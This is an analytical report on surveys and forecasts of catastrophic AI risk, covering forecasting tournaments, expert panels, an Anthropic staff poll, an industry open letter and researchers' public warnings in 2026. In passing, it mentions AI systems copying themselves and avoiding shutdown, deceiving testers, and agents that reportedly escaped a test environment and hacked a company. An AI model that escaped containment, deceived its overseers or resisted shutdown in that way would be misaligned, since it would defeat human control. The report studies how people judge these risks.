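The question whose answer would do most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the researchers' example of a typical pair, the sceptic, whom they call Blake, gave this finding a 15% chance, and the concerned participant, whom they call Yael, gave it 31.5%.

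| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers used the geometric mean of odds to combine the pair's forecasts of the finding into a single probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the expected reduction in disagreement is about 5%.

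Blake and Yael would end up further apart if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. The gap is expected to narrow because Yael would become less worried if evaluators didn't find them, and because the two disagree about how likely evaluators are to find them. If both had given this the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7, because consistent forecasters cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimates on average. A good crux therefore has to be something that the two sides predict differently.

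Arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. So even an open-minded sceptic would expect most cruxes to make little difference.

Several common topics of public debate had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. The median forecast that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought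 it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) halved their own estimates by 2030. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only if strong new evidence had appeared, and doubt that participants were merely deferring to them.

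### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what follows

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median probability that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

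A breakdown by period helps explain why the sceptics gave 0.1% for 2100 but 30% when the question covered a thousand years and included milder disasters.

| When a bad outcome from AI first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Adding the milder disasters raised the sceptics' figure for this century from 0.1% to 7.6%, and counting later centuries as well brings the figure to 30%. The extra time therefore matters more than the wider definition, as Karger's interpretation implies, but the definition matters too. These figures are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%.

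Even so, the groups disagreed about how dangerous AI is, not only about when the danger would arrive. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the median sceptic. Concerned participants thought that an advanced system with almost any goal would have reasons to seize resources and remove people who might interfere. Sceptics replied that this theory had not been demonstrated, and that hostile goals are a small fraction of all possible goals. They also expected robotics to lag behind and some important tasks to still need people. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

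One participant, Teshi, traced much of the dispute to which outcome each side treats as normal. A sceptic lists the steps that must all occur for humanity to die out. If there are four, each with a 30% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. A worried person lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If there are three, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8³, or 51%, so the risk is 49%. (These numbers are only illustrations.) Neither calculation contains a mistake, and events before 2030 are unlikely to show which list is the right starting point.

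### Three anonymous rounds

The Delphi method avoids direct confrontation. Participants answer anonymously and give reasons, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the written reasons can clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, partly through personal referrals and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

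The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody takes new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and companies make sensible and affordable efforts. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for four of the most severe risks.

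| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, all of them stayed above 5%. The experts thought that precautions would help, but the description of the mitigation scenario was so brief that they may each have imagined quite different policies.

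These percentages are much higher than the XPT's, but "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, so a cyberattack that cost businesses $150 billion and killed nobody would count. The XPT's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that such forecasting tournaments gave only 0.01–0.35% for AI catastrophe by 2030. The same person could consistently believe both sets of numbers. Nobody can convert the Delphi figures into extinction estimates, because the experts did not say how much of their "catastrophic" share was for financial losses, deaths or human extinction.

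Combining the risks into one overall chance of catastrophe would also mislead, and Saeri and colleagues warn against it. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but only if the risks were independent. These risks overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one disaster could trigger another.

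The experts agreed fairly well about who is most exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them. They still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm, especially from risks with no past cases, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The design was a weak test of whether argument changes minds, because the form in later rounds was pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which took no effort to keep. The panel also consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, so it probably included few people like the sceptical superforecasters.

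### Different starting points or closed minds

Reasonable people can keep disagreeing after a long discussion if they began with different assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann, which says that two perfectly rational people must have the same estimate if they start with identical probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate and that the other is rational. The sceptics and the concerned group didn't meet these conditions, because they started from different pictures of how the world usually changes and neither group trusted the other's reasoning very much.

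Such starting points can be very far apart when expressed as odds. An estimate of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. To move from the lower estimate to the higher, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Two months of discussing arguments that both sides largely knew would be unlikely to supply that. If both sides then saw a finding that doubled their odds, the sceptic would go from 0.12% to 0.24% and the concerned person from 20% to 33%. The gap in percentage points would grow by more than half, although both had responded to the evidence in the same way. A gap that persists or widens therefore doesn't prove that either side is being stubborn.

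The less charitable explanation is that people are attached to their conclusions and arguments don't change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that such motives may play a part, and the two sides do differ in their social ties. In the XPT, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the pressures are unequal, because AI safety researchers who are right about the danger are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Another reader defended the concerned group's long theoretical arguments on the grounds that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past as evidence.

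Evidence can change even beliefs that people are strongly attached to. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which conversations with an AI system, tailored to each person's reasons, produced a large and lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had considered such beliefs almost impossible to correct. But conspiracy theories usually make claims about past events that people can check, and there are few comparable facts about superhuman AI.

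Different starting assumptions seem to explain more of the disagreement than friends, career or temperament do. Several concerned participants lowered their risk estimates when governments began to react to AI, which would be unlikely if they were committed to alarm whatever happened. However, a person's starting assumptions may come from those same influences, so both explanations can be true of the same person.

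A better test would measure how people respond to evidence instead of how far apart they end up. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) takes this approach to political beliefs in two American studies with 6,181 participants, defining rigidity as updating one's beliefs less in response to evidence. For AI, researchers could show randomly chosen members of both groups either a worrying or a reassuring result from the same kind of safety test, and compare the changes in their odds. People who differ only in their starting points should shift by similar factors in both directions. Those defending a conclusion would accept the result that suits them and find fault with the other. It would also help to know whether the concerned group trusts long chains of theory, and sceptics distrust them, on subjects where the concerned group has nothing at stake.

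The adversarial collaboration also asked participants how they would update their estimates in response to future findings. In 2023 the median sceptic said that the risk would be 1%, about ten times the group's usual figure, if evaluators concluded that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. When that question closes at the end of 2030, researchers can compare these predictions with what participants then believe. Participants could mispredict their updates in good faith, as several concerned participants did when they expected new AI policies to matter little and then lowered their estimates because of policymakers' reactions. Sceptics may also have imagined a weak demonstration that only technically met the definition, while concerned participants imagined a system that could resist a government. For a fair comparison, both groups would need to agree beforehand on how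 serious a finding must be to count.

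## What AI researchers and trained forecasters answer

Only 22 people took part in the eight-week debate between sceptics and worriers. Much larger groups of researchers and forecasters have also given their views on how AI will affect the world, most recently in 2026. The typical respondent expects AI to do more good than harm, but still puts the chance of disaster at several per cent.

### Support for a slowdown

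In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

The result is a preference about policy and can't be converted into a probability. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 3% chance may want a slowdown because they consider 3% far too high a risk to everyone's lives, while one who gives it a 30% chance may oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to carry on regardless. "Slowing or stopping" also combines a moderate position with a drastic one, so the majority may include few people who want to stop.

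A narrow majority also depends heavily on who replies. If supporters of a slowdown were 1.5 times as likely to reply as opponents, a survey would report 60% support when the true figure was 50%.

The 2023 ESPAI allows a rough comparison with opinion three years earlier. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one. Part of the rise from 35% to more than half may come from the different question, because someone can feel most hopeful about the current speed and still accept a slowdown as a precaution.

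### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

LEAP's organisers use the word "expert" broadly. According to Murphy and colleagues, the panel had 339 experts at its launch in 2025: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, and 119 from think tanks and other policy organisations. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Fewer than a quarter of the experts are computer scientists, so the panel's median expert answer may differ a good deal from the median answer among AI researchers. The breadth is probably an advantage for questions about harm to society, because the damage a dangerous system does also depends on governments, hospitals and power grids.

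In 2026 the organisers asked for many forecasts twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

The ninth wave, in May and June, was about risks, and the tenth, in June and July, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the tenth wave's results. The table combines the median expert's answers from both waves.

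| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The Forecasting Research Institute counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, and as an AI catastrophe if AI directly causes it.

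To get an overall forecast, a panelist has to weight the risk in each world by how likely that world is. Someone who accepts both medians for 2100, and gives rapid progress a 40% chance and slow progress a 60% chance, arrives at 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 5.2%. Most people would also give some weight to a moderate world, but if the risk there lies between the other two, the overall figure must still fall between 2% and 10%. In the XPT in 2022, the median AI expert gave 12% for nearly the same outcome, and the median superforecaster 2.13%. LEAP's experts are therefore probably less worried than the XPT's AI experts were, possibly because the LEAP panel includes many economists and policy specialists.

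In the rapid scenario, the forecast rises by four percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and by five between 2050 and 2100. The forecast risk per year therefore falls by about half after 2050, as one would expect if powerful AI is most dangerous when it is new.

The forecast for 2100 is five times as high if progress is faster, but a policy that slowed AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. Some of the extra danger may come from conditions that accompany rapid progress, such as races between companies. The panelists did give a reason to expect a direct effect of speed, as both the optimists and the pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

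The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The median expert gave it a 15% chance by 2100 in the rapid world. The institute then calculated what share of each panelist's total came from AI, and the median share was 67% in the rapid world and roughly 30% in the slow one. Treating these medians as one person's answers puts the risk from everything except AI at about 5% in both worlds: 15% − 10% in the rapid one, and 2% ÷ 0.3 − 2%, or 4.7%, in the slow one. This is only a rough check because medians don't combine exactly, but it suggests that experts expect rapid progress to add a new danger without much reducing old ones such as pandemics and nuclear war.

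Panelists disagreed about whether AI can be separated from those other dangers. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial by themselves. The first group would count a pandemic that began in an AI-assisted laboratory toward the AI share of the risk, while the second might not, even if both thought it equally likely.

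### Smaller disasters and lost freedoms

Panelists consider a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups put the chance that such an event, if it occurs, comes by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying the medians gives about a 31% chance of an event by that date for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Panelists most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

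In the XPT, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction than experts did, yet here they are slightly more pessimistic than experts. They evidently accept that AI can do serious harm, but they seem to doubt that a disaster would grow until it killed a large part of humanity.

Some LEAP panelists thought the growth might stop because they expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of the world's population. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already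 released both models.

Catastrophe forecasts that count deaths also miss political harm. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research group that grades countries on democracy, classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be classed as authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Panelists who gave higher figures argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

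### Longer lives, more money, much the same satisfaction

Experts also forecast large benefits. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects deaths to fall by about a third by 2050 if AI progress is slow and by about 80% if it is rapid. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would contribute much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty.

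American life expectancy is now 79 years, so the median forecast of 95 by 2100 in the rapid world implies a gain of about 16 years. The same panel also gives that world a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. These forecasts are compatible because a median describes the middle of the range, and a person can expect 95 years in the middle case while still giving catastrophe a 10% chance.

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. At a sustained 5% a year, an economy doubles in 14 years instead of the 35 it takes at 2%. For developing economies, the forecast stays near 6%, close to their average in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that poorer countries would lose the route they have relied on to move from low-productivity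 to high-productivity work.

The forecasts of how satisfied people will be reflect almost none of this. In the Gallup World Poll, people around the world place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in more than a decade. The median forecast for 2040 is 5.5 to 5.6 for most groups of forecasters in most scenarios, and it never exceeds 6.1. Panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation had hardly shifted the average. Some also thought that the new wealth would be shared unequally, or that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose.

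A flat line on this ladder is weak evidence that people gain nothing, because the top rung stands for the best possible life, and people may imagine a better one as their circumstances improve. Another of the panel's forecasts suggests how large a gain the ladder can fail to measure. The median expert forecast that American chatbot users would on average need to be paid about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. In experiments in 2019, people wanted about $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, although the spread of search engines did little to the world's average life satisfaction. A minority of heavy users raises the $450 average, so the typical user would presumably accept less.

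### A more important technology

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP's panelists judged how important AI will be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

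In 2026 the experts on average gave Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 24% and Level 10 11%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That leaves 30% for everything below Level 8, the level of electricity. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters' average rose more.

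The comparison covers only the 264 people who answered twice, so newcomers to the panel can't have caused the rise. Most of the 264 stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

A technology can rank high on Silver's scale by doing great good or great harm, so we can't tell from the revision alone whether it reflects hope or fear. The panel was also asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, and 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive. Among the experts, 72.7% expected AI to make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

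### The 2023 baseline

ESPAI remains the main source on the views of AI researchers as a profession, but its latest published results on outcomes are from October 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. On 31 October 2025 it still described those results as "coming soon", and by January 2026 it had not posted them on its blog.

In the 2023 sample, 68.3% of respondents were net optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

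More than half of the respondents who saw an appreciable chance of catastrophe expected AI to turn out well. In all, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Optimists who did so made up about 33% of the whole sample (0.683 × 0.48), and worried respondents who were not optimists made up about 25%. Newspapers that divide researchers into optimists and doomsayers leave out the worried optimists.

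Researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. They seem to have become less hopeful about extremely good outcomes without becoming more worried about extremely bad ones, although the 2016 sample was much smaller and came from only two conferences.

Respondents agreed more about less extreme dangers. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. These results are consistent with those of Responsible AI UK, whose respondents seldom named the existential threat when asked the open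 question "What worries you most about AI?"

### Why researchers disagree

The spread in any set of forecasts comes partly from each forecaster's own stated uncertainty and partly from disagreement between forecasters. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts across all LEAP's questions. For example, suppose one expert expects economic growth of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation (a typical error) of one point. Both expectations are one point from their average of 3%, so disagreement and individual uncertainty contribute equally to the total variance.

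- Each expert's own uncertainty has a variance, the square of the standard deviation, of 1² = 1.
- The two central forecasts are each one point from their average of 3%, so the variance between experts is also 1.
- The total variance is 1 + 1 = 2, half from each source.

Disagreement among the panel's experts is therefore about as large as each expert's own uncertainty, which doesn't look like two camps certain of opposite things. But most of LEAP's questions are about things that can be measured, such as test scores and sales, and opinions about catastrophe may be more sharply divided.

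For a survey published in 2025, a researcher emailed 1,090 people to find out why experts disagree about AI's dangers, and 111 took part. Recipients had either at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or at least one accepted paper. Most were authors of papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The questions covered how well participants knew ideas from AI safety research, what they thought of its arguments, and which objections they found convincing.

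The answers fell into two clusters. People in one treated AI as a "controllable tool". On this view, a faulty system is an engineering problem, and its makers can correct the system or switch it off. People in the other treated AI as an "uncontrollable agent" that could pursue aims of its own and resist correction. If a system deceives its testers, people in the first cluster may see a fault to repair, while people in the second may see an early case of the behaviour they fear. With only 111 respondents, though, the clusters may be the two ends of a gradual range of opinion.

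The clusters disagreed about how important safety research is, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a theory behind those risks. It holds that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks disputing a version of this idea.

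The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Many researchers may be unworried because they have never encountered the arguments, in which case better teaching would raise concern. Alternatively, worried people may be more familiar with the concepts because they have more reason to read about safety, even if the reading never changes anyone's mind.

Suppose 50 of 100 researchers are worried before they read anything. Twenty of the worried researchers and one of the others then read about AI safety, and nobody changes their opinion. Of the 21 who now know the vocabulary, 20 are worried, or 95%. Of the 79 who don't, 30 are worried, or 38%. A survey would show a strong link between familiarity and concern, even though reading had no effect on concern. The actual survey sample also included safety researchers, who learn the concepts for their work and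 usually chose that work because they were concerned.

Evidence from people followed over time is mixed. The Harvard talk raised most newcomers' estimates, but eight weeks of reading and debate hardly changed those of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. Exposure may matter most for people who haven't yet formed a view. Ignorance can't explain all low estimates, because those sceptics could state most of the other side's case. It also doesn't reliably lead to low estimates, since the ESPAI respondents who had thought least about the subject gave the same median risk as the whole sample.

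## What people inside AI companies say

Fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts came from the AI industry when the panel began, and ESPAI was open to anyone who had published at selected venues. Neither source separates out the views of staff and leaders at the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. These people see new models before anyone else does, so politicians and journalists pay close attention to their worries. Surveys have recorded what some of them expect AI to be able to do, but the evidence on how dangerous they think it is comes mostly from an open letter, social media posts and interviews.

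### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults largely the same questions about AI's future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers, and *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the two samples.

| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
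| People who answered | 10,980 | 1,334 |
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The adults' figures for their own work cover only people with jobs, and the 26% figure covers only those who use AI at work. The two groups rated today's AI about equally, so they disagree mainly about the next few years.

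The polling firm Morning Consult collected 16,395 completed forms from an opt-in online panel, removed repeat respondents and weighted the rest to match the adult population. Such a panel has no ordinary response rate, because its members volunteer. The staff answers came from an internal poll that covered every department, and Anthropic did not weight them. The study's key findings do not include a response rate for staff. The 1,334 replies would be two thirds of a workforce of 2,000 but a third of one of 4,000.

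Missing answers are unlikely to explain the gap over Nobel-level discoveries. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left these people out. If 21% chose "don't know" on this question and all of them leaned towards yes, the public's figure would rise from 39% to 52% (0.79 × 39% + 21%). If only half of Anthropic's staff replied, the figure for the whole staff would be 52% only if 13% of those who didn't reply expected such a discovery, compared with 91% of those who did.

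When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the public's figure had risen to 44%.

The question was only whether AI would be technically able to match a skilled professional at a task, so none of this measures confidence that things will go well. A Nobel-level discovery could be a cure for dementia or a way to make a virus deadlier, and an employee who expects one may be delighted or frightened. People who expect AI to be more capable may even be more afraid, since LEAP's median expert considered an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

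The study does include one bad outcome, unemployment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff apparently differ from other people only in how much they think AI will soon be able to do, and are no more optimistic about how a given level of AI ability would affect the labour market.

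That view may come from their unusual workplace. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Staff may be seeing changes that will later reach other workplaces, or they may be generalising from a company where much of the work is writing software, which AI does especially well.

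Anthropic also chose the questions and ran the staff poll itself, and one of the study's authors sits on the company's economic advisory council. Employees were telling their employer how good its product would become, weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public. An outside pollster who promised anonymity might have received more cautious answers.

### A growth rate that nobody forecast

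The most quoted number from the study is 17.1%, the growth of the American economy in 2030 implied by the median employee's answers. The corresponding figure for the public is 5.4%. Both figures come from an economic model, not directly from respondents. Anthropic used the model to calculate growth from each person's beliefs about what AI will be able to do, how widely firms will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap between the two groups.

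People who forecast growth directly give much lower figures. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed employees of the companies behind the leading models, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each group's median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in 28 years, compared with a little over four years at 17.1%.

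The two surveys reached different employees at different times, and Karger and colleagues published theirs in March, before the summer's rapid advances. But the public's figure also falls, from 5.4% to 2.5%, when people forecast growth themselves, so much of the difference probably comes from the method. People may forget to allow for their own beliefs about AI when they forecast growth, or the model may leave out obstacles they have in mind.

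Anthropic's model also doesn't include disaster as an outcome. Gizmodo criticised the company for publishing projections of the economy in 2030 that left out the possibility of everyone dying. If an employee expected AI either to enrich the world or to end it, the results would show only that they expected fast growth.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They begin with the hope that AI could bring "a dramatically better future", then warn that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress.

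The signatories want the American government to back an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling that speed. They want these means to exist in case the world needs them, because no company or country can slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not call for a stop or a pause.

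A copy of the list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employs 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 work elsewhere. The signatories include chief scientists and safety researchers, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Willison later put the total at 1,324.

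Almost half of the first day's signatures came from Anthropic, so the list is a poor guide to the balance of opinion across the industry. It also doesn't show that most people at Anthropic agreed. At least 1,334 people worked there two weeks later, when the company polled its staff, so the 533 who signed were at most about 40% of the workforce. Some of the others may have disagreed, and some may not have got round to signing.

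Like support for a slowdown, a signature can't be turned into a probability. An employee who sees little risk of catastrophe might sign because a way to slow or stop AI is worth having even if the risk is small, and a very worried colleague might refuse because the letter doesn't demand a pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which made it easier for their staff to sign without thinking much about the risk.

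Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, both signed the text. Six weeks later Coxon resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, while Amodei continued to run it. Although they had agreed on the text, they disagreed about whether it was right to keep building AI.

An earlier statement has the same limitation. In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, TIME reported. In the 2024 poll, 40% of the Harvard students agreed with the same sentence. The sentence doesn't specify how large the risk is, so someone who thinks it is one in a thousand could endorse it.

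### September 2026

The public was already nervous about AI by the end of the summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On Sunday 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky, and that he favoured slowing down.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his judgement that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to be first because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He also claimed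 that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

Two of his former colleagues backed him the same evening, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years".

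VandeHei and Allen summed up all three posts as a warning that AI could destroy humanity "this decade". Only Coxon gave that timeframe. Hubinger's extended to 2036, and he was the only one of the three to give a probability.

Within days, Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many readers were learning for the first time that AI researchers routinely discuss how likely they think human extinction is. Some commentators considered Hubinger's post a blunder, and others suspected it was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on the danger.

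Axios attributes the shock to people interpreting the number differently. Inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare it with the risks they accept in ordinary life. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't yet know how to make it safe.

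The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an aircraft engineer's 10% would rest on test flights and crash records, whereas Hubinger's is a subjective probability that could as easily have been 7% or 15%. But the public's reaction doesn't depend on the exact figure, since few people would board at 3% either. The fact that the 10% reflects uncertainty isn't much comfort, because not knowing whether a bridge will hold is a good reason to close it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is arguably more informative than his number, because other specialists can examine that claim.

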